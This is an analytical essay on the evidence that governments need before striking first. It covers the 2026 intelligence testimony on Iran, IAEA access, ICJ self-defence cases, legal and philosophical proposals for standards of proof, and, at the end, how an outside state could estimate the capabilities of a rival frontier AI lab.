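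Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. He blamed Israeli pressure for the war. His letter alone would be weak evidence, because his centre tracks terrorist groups rather than nuclear programmes and an official who resigns in protest has a cause to argue. Newsday reported that Trump tried to distance himself from Kent.

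Gabbard's testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee the next day carries more weight, because she was presenting the agencies' agreed view. Hall and Schneid (2026), writing in Time, quote the written version, which described Iran's enrichment programme as "obliterated" and said, "There has been no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability." The New American's *Gabbard Roasted in Senate Hearing, Written Testimony Contradicts Trump* reproduces a further sentence, which said the agencies were watching for early signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorise a weapons programme. This implies that they had not yet seen any authorisation.

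Gabbard did not read this passage aloud. When Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether she had dropped it because it contradicted the president, she answered that time was running long (Rev, transcript of *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26*, 2026). She told the committee instead that before the war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" and was refusing to admit inspectors to key sites (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). The agencies' published threat assessment differed from both, and Foreign Policy quotes it as saying that Iran was "intending to try to recover".

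A generous reader can reconcile the three accounts by supposing that Iran cleared rubble, repaired laboratories and made plans without touching its centrifuges. Iran would then have been recovering without rebuilding enrichment. But that reading supports the written version on whether Iran was rebuilding enrichment, the point that mattered most to the case for war. According to Zeale, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard about the finding, she confirmed that it was the agencies' own.

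Ratcliffe was firmer. Senator John Cornyn asked him whether anything indicated that Iran had given up its nuclear ambitions or its wish for missiles that could threaten American troops and allies. Ratcliffe said no, "the intelligence reflects the contrary", and confirmed that he disagreed with Kent. Cornyn's question shifted the burden of proof by asking for evidence that Iran had stopped. Kent had claimed that no attack was about to happen, and Ratcliffe answered with evidence that Iran had not given up its ambitions, though almost nobody had suggested that it had. A country can keep an ambition for decades, as Iran seems to have done, without being about to act on it.

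### Who decides what is imminent

Ossoff then asked Gabbard whether the agencies had assessed that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. She replied that only the president could determine what was an imminent threat. When Ossoff asked again, she said it was "not the intelligence community's responsibility". In *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Jacobson (2026) asked specialists about the exchange.

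Stephen Marrin, who directs a university programme in intelligence analysis, said that nobody doubted Iran was some kind of threat. The debate was over "how much of a threat, how imminent, and with what consequences", which he thought was "absolutely" the agencies' job to judge. Robert Turner, a specialist in national security law, listed questions that analysts would have answered for the president: whether Iran was seeking nuclear weapons, when it might have them, whether it would use them except in defence, and against whom. But Mark Chandler, a lecturer in intelligence studies, stressed that the agencies should never suggest policy.

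Calling an attack "imminent" combines a forecast with a judgment about how likely and how soon an attack must be to count. If analysts told a president that there was a 20% chance of an Iranian attack on American bases within a month, and that the United States would probably have two days' warning, one president might call that imminent and another might not, and neither would be contradicting the analysts. Someone who answers to voters should set those thresholds and decide how to respond. But a president who announced from that estimate that Iran was going to attack next week would be making a factual claim that the analysts had not made, and they would be entitled to say so.

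Leavitt's statement combined a forecast with a claim about authority. The forecast was that Iran "was going to attack the United States first," which is the kind of judgment intelligence agencies exist to check. She also said that the president determines what constitutes a threat because the Constitution and the voters gave him that power. This is a reasonable account of who may decide, but it is not evidence that the forecast was right.

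Gabbard had some reason for caution. "Imminent" is also a legal word, and a state's right to strike first may depend on it. Critics had also attacked the 2007 estimate on Iran for straying into policy. She could still have answered the factual part without using the word, as she had in her written testimony. Ratcliffe, however, testified at the same hearing that Iran "posed an immediate threat at this time", the kind of judgment that Gabbard said only the president could make.

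### What the attacks hid

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The bombing started that morning. The agency stopped its work in Iran and at the end of the month withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on a way to resume it, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on the country's nuclear programme. By late January 2026 the agency was warning that it would soon be unable to rule out the diversion of nuclear material, and war followed a month later.

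As a result, the agency does not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to its report of 13 November 2026. It is "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It cannot locate the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, nor some 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. Inspectors have been able to visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Grossi believes that much of the most enriched material is still in tunnels at Isfahan, but he bases this on a "widespread impression", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

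A small hidden plant would be enough to enrich Iran's 60% uranium for a bomb. Turning 42 kg of it into one bomb's worth at 90% takes about 126 more units of separative work. If each centrifuge does five units a year, 175 of them would finish in under eight weeks. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had concentrated centrifuges under Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz, and that Israel had tracked the move.

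Without inspectors, finding no sign that Iran is diverting uranium to a weapon is much weaker evidence than it used to be. In an invented example, analysts see a 10% chance that diversion has begun. If daily inspections would miss it 5% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If satellites and spies alone would miss it 70% of the time, seeing nothing lowers it only to 7%. Israel's spies in Iran are clearly very good, so the true miss rate may be lower than 70%, but they still have to find uranium that inspectors used to be shown.

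The loss also offsets some of the delay that the bombing caused. An outside government needs warning time, which is the time Iran would take to build a weapon minus the time it takes others to notice that Iran has started. In June 2025 Iran was three to six months from a bomb, but inspectors would have noticed missing uranium within days. Iran is now nine to twelve months away, but if the outside world took six months longer to notice, the warning time would be no longer than before. In June 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War* reported that unnamed Western officials thought the risk of a covert Iranian bomb was greater than before the first strikes. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with this calculation.

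Iran is obliged to account for its uranium, as Iraq was for its old bombs, and its refusal looks bad, but it is weaker evidence than it would have been before the bombing. Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Whatever it intends, a government that expects another raid has reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, because it may fear that the attackers will learn anything it tells inspectors. Tabnak makes the narrower point that the November report does not prove diversion, only that the agency can no longer rule it out. The agency's board had nevertheless referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

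### What Iran's new leaders want

Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons in the 1990s, died in the first strikes of the war, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that US intelligence believes the son is far more interested in a bomb than his father was. He reportedly wants a warhead small enough for a long-range missile and sees little value in a crude device that would be hard to put on a missile, an idea Iran was said to be exploring in 2024. If so, the weapon he wants would take longer to build than a crude device.

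The officials cautioned that much of the intelligence about Mojtaba's views dates from before the war, when he did not have the power to order a bomb. He was wounded on 28 February and by late July had not appeared in public. The evidence therefore does not show that the attack changed his mind, but the attack may have had the same effect by giving the decision to a man who already leaned towards a weapon. Killing a cautious leader is one way an attack can turn a harmless target into a dangerous one, and the action threshold formula in the section on Osirak includes the chance of this as *q*.

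In June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Khamenei said he had approved it but disagreed "as a matter of principle". Each side soon accused the other of breaking it, and it lapsed in August. The New York Times noted that a finding about the new leader's wishes could become a reason to escalate. Anyone who escalated for that reason would be citing a danger that the earlier attack had probably increased.

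### The case for attacking without proof of a decision

Defenders of the attacks think critics ask for the wrong proof, because outsiders may learn too late of a decision to build a bomb. The law professor Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, warned that governments could not expect evidence as clear as the 1962 photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. They would more often have circumstantial evidence that suggests a likelihood, as in Powell's presentation on Iraq. A state that must wait for certainty about its rival's intent will almost never be able to act.

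What Iran had already done, on this view, was enough. It had enriched uranium far beyond the needs of its power station, hidden nuclear work from inspectors, and planned five warheads before 2003. It had armed groups that attacked Israelis and Americans, and Ratcliffe agreed with Cornyn that it had effectively been at war with the West since 1979. The missing decision also matters less over a long period than on any one day. If there is a 10% chance each year that Iran's leaders will order a bomb, there is a 41% chance that they will do so within five years. (The 10% is invented, but few analysts would call it absurd.)

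Another argument for attacking was that the opportunity to do so was closing. Iran had a site under a mountain and was rebuilding its missiles, which the White House described as part of a "protective shield" around its nuclear work. In the Wall Street Journal's account of the debate before the war, summarised in Ynet's Hebrew edition (2026), Netanyahu urged Trump to use the opportunity while it lasted. Vice President JD Vance argued that Iran would give up its nuclear programme in negotiations.

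This is a serious argument, and much better than the claim of an imminent attack. It is also an argument for prevention, and its supporters would have made a stronger case by saying so. The difficulty is that the calculation also depends on how likely Iran is to decide to build a weapon. If the attacks raised the yearly chance of that decision from 10% to 20%, the chance over five years would rise from 41% to 67%, and adding six months to the time needed to build a weapon would do little to offset that. In Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*, Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's atomic energy commission, doubts that the military damage will delay Iran by more than another two or three years. He thinks that only inspections and an Iranian decision to give up the military programme would have a lasting effect.

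The agencies also forecast the war's consequences better than its advocates did. In 2025 they told Congress that Iran could strike across the region if attacked and disrupt energy shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports that officials warned Trump before the war that Iran might close the strait, hit American forces and survive an attempt to change its regime. Iran did all three. Trump said afterwards that not even the greatest experts had expected it to hit the Gulf states.

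The opportunity did not close in 2025, since the allies were able to attack again eight months later. The June raids may have helped to keep it open by destroying air defences, so this does not prove Israel was wrong to hurry. But an opportunity that always seems about to close is a poor guide to when to act. By December 2026 Netanyahu, who had lost his parliamentary majority in October, was seeking American support for another attack. Infokava's *Netanyahu backed off striking Iran after failing to get Trump's support* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that he dropped a plan to attack that week when he failed to get it. Israeli officials have also shown Washington intelligence that Iran is developing chemical weapons, according to the New York Times journalist Jonathan Swan, cited in Kosmo's *Netanyahu drängt Trump zu neuen Angriffen auf den Iran* (2026). Many who have seen the intelligence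 do not think Iran means to use these weapons first.

Uncertainty about Iran's capability has now become a reason for restraint. US agencies believe with low confidence that Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, but the estimate has weighed on the administration's debate about another attack, according to The Times of Israel's *US intelligence believes Iran could still have up to 2,500 missiles*. On 2 December Rubio said that Trump saw no need for military action for now because economic pressure was working. Yet all the conditions that defenders had called sufficient for an attack in February remained. Iran's uranium was still missing, its leaders were no friendlier, and it was digging in.

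## What standards of proof law and ethics have proposed

When a government attacks another country and claims self-defence, its legal claim depends on facts that it alone usually judges. In a few cases, though, the attacked country has sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, and the judges have had to decide what the attacker must prove.

### Self-defence in court

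The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". O'Connell (2002) argues in *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* that the attack must have happened or be under way, and that a state that wants to act sooner needs the Council's approval. Other lawyers think Article 51 preserved an older right to strike first at an imminent attack. The classic statement of that right followed the Caroline incident of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

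The Court has declined to choose between these views. Its judgments concern alleged past attacks, which should be easier to prove than future ones, and the states that used force in response still failed to prove their case.

Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for arming rebels and mining its harbours. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the evidence did not show the Nicaraguan government was responsible for the supplies, and that supplying weapons was in any case not an armed attack, as O'Connell recounts. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, partly because, it said, much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence that it would not show to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

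In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States had attacked them after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American frigate, so it had to prove that Iran was responsible for both. Its evidence on the mine included serial numbers matching those of mines found aboard an Iranian ship. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and because doubt remained, they rejected the plea of self-defence. They also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, on other grounds. They added that the test of necessity is objective and leaves the attacker no discretion.

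Uganda also failed to prove its case in *Armed Activities* (2005). It had sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998, citing attacks by rebels based there, but the Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved. The judges were wary of evidence that came from a single source or that a party had prepared for the case, and they preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. Most of the American agencies' evidence on Iraq's mobile laboratories would have fared poorly under these rules. The Court also called Uganda's stated security aims "essentially preventative" and held that Article 51 did not cover them.

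The attacker carries the burden of proof, but how strong the proof must be is unsettled. The International Court of Justice has asked for "convincing" evidence in one case and "sufficient" or "satisfactory" evidence in others. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in *Oil Platforms* that the Court had not explained which standard it was applying. The only general agreement she saw was that a graver charge needs more certain evidence.

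An older case is more helpful to a state that suspects hidden weapons. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court accepted that a victim often cannot get direct proof of events on another state's territory. It let such victims rely more on circumstantial evidence but did not shift the burden of proof. Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it.

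The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, and it is slow. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million, more than 23 years after Ugandan troops entered the country.

### Degrees of certainty

Some lawyers would allow a state to act earlier than Webster did, but the earlier it acts, the less it can know. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, arranges the positions by time. In outline:

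| Threat | What the attacker must know | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An attack about to begin | Who will attack, when and where, with virtual certainty | Wide |
| A definite course of action that will soon lead to an attack | Good reasons to think the attack likely, near and very harmful | Some states and scholars |
| A possible attack at some unknown time and place | No such certainty | A minority |

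Her example of the middle case is a government about to give nuclear weapons to terrorists. Concrete intelligence of the transfer could justify bombing the weapons store, but a general worry that the government might someday transfer such weapons could not.

The requirement that an attack be imminent is partly a rule of evidence. Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, points out that a state that waits until a specific attack is about to occur is less likely to be mistaken, because by then the rival will probably have shown its true intentions. If lawyers relax the requirement, they need another safeguard against error. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general proposed one, that a state with "good arguments for preventive military action, with good evidence to support them" should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise an attack.

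Governments may be relaxing the demand in practice. They condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 but said almost nothing about its raid on al-Kibar in 2007, though Syria was far from having a bomb. Deeks thinks this may reflect a greater fear of nuclear weapons in the hands of unpredictable states, but she does not infer a new rule from one case. Syria had also hidden its reactor and had few allies, whereas Iraq had let inspectors in.

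### Waxman's objective test

Intelligence about hidden weapons will rarely satisfy a court that rejects "highly suggestive" evidence. Waxman (2009) starts from this problem in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*. He argues that the intelligence in future crises will be "open to reasonable debate", contrary to a picture drawn from Margaret Thatcher, and that nobody will be able to settle it to a high level of certainty, contrary to one drawn from the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei.

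Waxman proposes a test of objective reasonableness. The attacker's belief that the weapons exist, and its judgment that force is necessary, must be reasonable on the information available. The attacker would not have to prove that the weapons exist, but its leader's sincere belief in them would not be enough. Waxman wants the test to be a narrow exception to the rule that the Security Council must authorise force, and thinks that the exception and the rule can reinforce each other. For example, a state that had put its evidence to the Council and let inspectors test it could more easily show that its belief was reasonable.

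Waxman argues that choosing evidence rules means choosing which risks to accept, and the treatment of obstruction illustrates this. In an invented example, 20% of suspected states have weapons, and 90% of those obstruct inspectors, as do 30% of the innocent ones. Obstruction then raises the probability of weapons from 20% to 43%. If 60% of innocent states obstruct, perhaps to keep their neighbours afraid of them, it raises the probability to only 27%. Lawyers could still adopt a firm presumption against any state that obstructs, since that would give governments a strong reason to admit inspectors. But to discourage secrecy, they would be accepting attacks on some innocent states.

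A state's past conduct can be better evidence of how it would use weapons than of whether it has them. Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s was strong evidence that Saddam Hussein would use such weapons if he had them, but much weaker evidence that he still had them in 2003.

The reasonableness test would have separated the chemical weapons claim against Iraq from the nuclear one. The WMD Commission thought it sensible to suspect that Iraq had kept a chemical weapons capability, so that belief would probably pass. The nuclear claim would have been doubtful in October 2002, and by March 2003 ElBaradei had publicly undermined it. A government has to keep up with the evidence until it attacks. It also has to show that force is necessary, and a reasonable suspicion that Iraq had some old gas shells would hardly make an invasion necessary.

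The test has two serious weaknesses. The first is that a government that attacks on secret intelligence keeps the evidence to itself and may never face a judge. In American law, by contrast, a police officer who shoots a man holding a telephone may have to convince a court that a reasonable officer would have mistaken it for a gun. Judges and juries have given "reasonable" a meaning through many such cases. The second weakness is that a reasonable mistake would be lawful, so the country under attack would bear all the harm from its rival's honest error.

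### Doyle's four criteria

The political scientist Michael Doyle would require a state to assess four things before striking first, which Deeks summarises:

- lethality, or how much harm the threatened attack would do
- likelihood, or how probable it is
- legitimacy, or whether the proposed response satisfies the traditional principles of just war
- legality, or how lawfully the target has behaved at home and abroad, and whether the response is lawful

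A state would also have to try the Security Council first, but it could go ahead without the Council's approval.

Lethality and likelihood correspond to *L* and *p* in the action threshold, so a remote chance of an enormous loss could count for a good deal. Legality includes the target's record, such as broken treaties and obstructed inspections, which risks counting the same fact twice. If a government expels inspectors, analysts might raise their estimate of the likelihood of an attack, and a leader might then count the expulsion again when judging legality.

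Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposes a similar list that includes the size and probability of the threat, whether peaceful alternatives remain, and whether the attack fits the purposes of the UN Charter. The British judge Christopher Greenwood is more specific, requiring evidence that the rival has the weapons and intends to use them. The strike on Osirak would have failed this requirement, as would the American case against Iran in 2026, since US agencies had reported no weapon and no decision to build one.

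Deeks observes that scholars largely agree on the factors and that the difficulty lies in applying them to real threats. Some critics doubt that any list would restrain a government determined to attack. That seems right if the government alone judges whether a threat meets the factors. In 2002 the Bush administration could have judged Iraq to be lethal, likely to attack and a serial lawbreaker, and only the third judgment would still have looked correct after the war.

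### Buchanan and Keohane: answering for the claim

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane put less weight on the standard of proof than on the penalty for being wrong. Under their scheme, a state that wants to attack would make an evidence-based case to the Security Council and agree beforehand to let an impartial body review the attack afterwards. The reviewers would compare the state's claims with what they found, and judge whether its justification was reasonable and its force proportionate. The state would face sanctions if its claims had been unjustified. States that had opposed the attack would also be held accountable for their statements, so a government that had wrongly vouched for the target could be penalized.

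A state whose case failed in the Council could take it to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Both men later grew sceptical of this alternative because Russia, China and others would see it as a hostile alliance.

Their notes address some obvious ways to cheat. A powerful state might promise compensation and then not pay, so before attacking it could place the money with a third party, as the United States and Iran did with disputed funds when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. It might also veto the reviewers' report. The Council could prevent that by agreeing in advance to treat votes on the report as procedural, since procedural votes need only nine of its fifteen members and are not subject to veto.

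A deposit would also reveal something about the attacker's confidence. Suppose a state has to put up $50 billion, which it forfeits if the reviewers find against it. Its expected loss is $2.5 billion if it privately sees a 5% chance of that, and $20 billion if it sees a 40% chance. A government that was exaggerating would therefore be more reluctant to pay than one that believed its own case. The deposit would do much less to prevent honest errors, such as most American analysts' belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

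The scheme suits claims about capability better than claims about intent, which inspectors could not settle even with free access. They may not get access, because a bombing raid, unlike an occupation, leaves the accused government in charge of the site, as in Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. The reviewers would then have to report that the facts were unclear, and the verdict would again depend on the burden of proof. If doubt counted against the attacker, the target could win by refusing access, whereas an attacker given the benefit of the doubt could avoid a bad verdict by bombing without occupying the site.

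In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), Steven Lee objects to the premise that preventive force can be justified at all. A careful procedure reduces the chance of a mistake, but it does not make the people under attack guilty of anything.

### Luban: what if every state had the same licence?

The philosopher David Luban tests a rule by what would happen if most states followed it. In *Preventive War* (2004), he grants that a state may sometimes correctly believe that its security is worth fighting for and that it is better to fight now than later. He still rejects a general licence to act on that belief, because it would produce too many wars.

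The licence would cover many pairs of rivals. During the Cold War it would have allowed the Soviet Union or the United States to strike first whenever either saw a military opening. Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 that India and Pakistan could use the same principle against each other. It would also apply where judgment is least reliable, since reasonable people disagree about distant threats and frightened leaders misjudge them. Once a war has begun, nobody can find out whether the forecast of the threat was right.

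Luban's most original point is that the licence itself creates threats. A state that may attack on suspicion is more dangerous to its neighbours, who may then attack it for that reason. Suppose each of two rivals sees a 10% chance that the other will attack out of ambition, and adds half of whatever chance it thinks the other sees of an attack from it. Both settle at 20%, which is 10% plus half of 20%. If a licence to strike first raises the fraction from a half to 80%, both settle at 50%. That is above the 40% threshold in the earlier invented war, though neither side has become more ambitious. Governments could also abuse the licence by exaggerating threats, but Luban gives this less weight because his other objections hold even when everyone is honest.

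Luban accepts a narrower rule for what he calls rogue states. These have a militarist policy, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. His model is Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. Under his rule, only the likely victim may attack such a state. Iraq met the description, but Luban thought its weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so the United States and Britain had no right to invade on this ground. Good evidence that Saddam was seeking a nuclear weapon and would pass it to terrorists would have changed that conclusion, but not a fear that Saddam's successors might do so.

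On this rule the victim need not show that the attack is close in time, but it must be very likely. Luban suggests 80% as an example of a threshold and then warns against reaching it by adding up the years. If the yearly chance of attack is *p*, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to the threshold *T* gives

*N* = log(1 − *T*) / log(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and *T* is 80%, *N* is a little over 15 years. If *p* is 5%, *N* is about 31 years. So a rival that will probably not attack this year or next is almost certain to attack eventually if the planner looks far enough ahead. Luban objects that a 10% yearly chance suggests a rival with no present intention of attacking, so the long-run figure mostly measures the chance that something will change. He would have analysts look at the rival's history, policy and probable intentions instead.

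His objection applies directly to the argument that Iran's leaders would order a bomb sooner or later. It does not entirely refute that argument, because a state about to lose its only chance to attack has a reason to look further ahead. But if a distant possibility is enough to justify force, it would justify attacking almost every armed rival.

Luban cannot show by experiment that a ban saves lives, so he relies on the record of the twentieth century, when states that treated war as an ordinary tool of policy killed tens of millions. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model the decision to use force against "rogue" states and argue that, under certain conditions, the law should extend self-defence beyond imminent threats. Luban's view is closer to theirs than it sounds, since he makes an exception for the same kind of state. The weakness of his exception is that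 the frightened state decides for itself which of its rivals is a rogue.

### Who sees the secret evidence, and who pays for a mistake

According to *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, a government can be held to account only if its judges have the information they need and can punish it. Most of the proposals do not provide for either.

| Proposal | Who checks the secret evidence before the attack | What happens if it proves false |
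|---|---|---|
| International Court | Nobody | The attack is unlawful, and the attacker may owe compensation if the Court can hear the case |
| Waxman | The attacker, and the Council if the attacker goes there | Nothing, if the mistake was reasonable |
| Doyle | The attacker; the Council hears the case but cannot stop it | The criteria themselves set no penalty |
| Buchanan and Keohane | The Council, or a coalition of democracies | An impartial finding, then sanctions |
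| Luban | The threatened state | No penalty, and the mistake may never come to light |

Even Buchanan and Keohane's scheme provides only a weak check before an attack, because the Security Council can judge only the evidence the attacker chooses to show it. When Colin Powell presented Curveball's story in 2003, for example, no member could question Curveball. A useful reviewer would need to see the raw reports, the dissents and the names of agencies that had refused to vouch for a source. The White House office that Stern and Wiener proposed could see all this, but it would work for the president.

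Governments reply that outside review is slow and leads to leaks. Buchanan and Keohane accept that delay has drawbacks. They note that Britain and France had better evidence of Germany's intentions in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping Germany had become much harder. Leaks may be the greater danger, since a warning to Syria in 2007 might have led it to load fuel into its reactor early.

Most preventive attacks follow long preparation, which weakens the objection that review would take too long. Israel's efforts against Osirak began two years before the raid, and months passed between the photographs of al-Kibar and the attack on it. Applying Waxman's or Doyle's criteria would take weeks. The risk of leaks is a harder problem, though reviewers need to see only the evidence, not the plan of attack, and a government under suspicion usually knows that it is.

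Whether review is worth a few leaks depends on how the harm of a preventive attack compares with the harm of the threat. In the earlier set of 100 suspected programmes, the group with middling evidence contained 6 real threats and 20 harmless programmes. If reviewers clear 15 of the harmless ones but also wrongly clear 1 real threat, and a leak lets another real one escape, review avoids 17 preventive attacks and lets 2 threats through. Assuming the attacks would always have worked, review is worthwhile as long as each threat does less than 8.5 times the harm of an attack. In the invented war, the feared loss was 5 times the harm of the war, so review is worthwhile. It is far from worthwhile for a raid that kills 500 people to avert a million deaths, unless raids on harmless targets would provoke some of them into arming.

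Review after the attack cannot warn the target, so governments have less excuse for refusing it. Deeks suggests that the argument over pre-emption may depend less on law than on whether attackers disclose their intelligence, as the United States did for al-Kibar. If other governments come to expect disclosure, a state with weak evidence will hesitate to attack. *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, by Buchanan and Keohane, outlines an informal system of accountability for drone strikes that would not need a treaty. States would set out their decision procedures in advance and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards, and an ombudsperson could investigate and publicise abuses.

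If a state discloses its evidence only after an attack, it can choose what to release once it knows what it hit. A state could guard against this by leaving a sealed statement with a third party before the attack, listing its claims, its confidence in each and the dissents. The 2002 US estimate on Iraq served this purpose by accident. It recorded, before anyone could search the country, that the Energy Department did not believe Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. But the United States had never agreed to be judged by that document, and Iraq received no compensation for the error.

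## How much an outside state can know about a rival AI lab

Governments have argued about preventive force mostly over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some writers expect the same argument over artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seems to be heading for dominance, a thesis called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Like the raid on Osirak, such an attack would depend on a forecast of the target's capabilities and its owners' intentions.

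The target would be a frontier AI lab, a developer of the most capable general AI models. Most are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A lab trains a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights. The finished model is a file containing those weights. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train the model.

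### Why chips reveal less than uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because a state that controls the supply of either can decide who gets it. The comparison is useful for export controls, but much less useful for judging how close a rival is to a dangerous capability.

Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium, measure its enrichment and divide by the amount a bomb needs. The amount per bomb depends on physics and hardly changes from year to year. Nobody knows an equivalent figure for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates the training compute of many models and also combines their test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its figures for five models, with compute in trillion trillion operations, show how loosely the two are connected:

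| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | Epoch's label for the estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 139 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145 |

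R1 matched Grok 3 with about one ninetieth of the compute. By comparison, the estimates of Osirak's plutonium output, which seemed far apart, differed only by a factor of eight. Compute still matters, since a lab that keeps its methods the same usually gets a better model by using more. But labs keep improving their methods, so the compute needed to reach a given score falls over time. Epoch gives no compute figure for many leading American models.

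Inspectors can also detect the theft of uranium more easily than the theft of a model's weights, because stolen uranium is missing from the stockpile, while a spy can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

An analyst also has no fixed level of ability to look for. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, has no discrete threshold. He thinks a country's safety would depend on how far behind the leader it was, so an analyst would have to estimate the abilities of both sides.

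### What an outsider can watch

Chip purchases limit what a lab can train, and governments can track them through customs records and export licences, although smuggling leaves gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know reliably where the best chips are. But governments could not tell from even a perfect count what the chips are for. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Arnold imagines US officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

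Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and analysts can roughly estimate the number of chips inside from the power supply. A site drawing 100 megawatts would have about 71,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, took 1.4 kilowatts. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site would do about 2.5 trillion trillion a day, enough to repeat R1's training in under two days and Grok 3's in about 140. These inputs are round numbers for chips of that period. An analyst watching the site's power use might therefore notice a project like Grok 3 but would probably miss one like R1.

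Heavy power use at a data center can also come from a busy commercial service. If 22 of a country's 50 data centers run at full power, including the only 2 that are training a secret model, then a data center running at full power has only a 9% chance of being one of those 2.

Job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers show which problems a lab is working on, though not whether it has solved them. Papers reveal methods that worked, usually some time afterwards. An end to publication can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission and inferred that the work had become secret. Silence from an AI company is weaker evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

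Released models are the best evidence, because outsiders can test them. Several Chinese companies publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). No government suspected of a nuclear weapons programme has ever given its rivals a bomb to test. CAISI also reported that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Z.ai went public in January 2026, and listed companies have to publish accounts.

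### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Investors had assumed that a model this good required enormous quantities of Nvidia's chips, and a week later the American chipmaker lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

Arnold thinks R1 may also have surprised US intelligence. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised" and took this as a sign that the agencies had not warned them. This evidence is indirect, and any warning would probably have been classified. An official who had ignored a warning would also have a motive to claim surprise.

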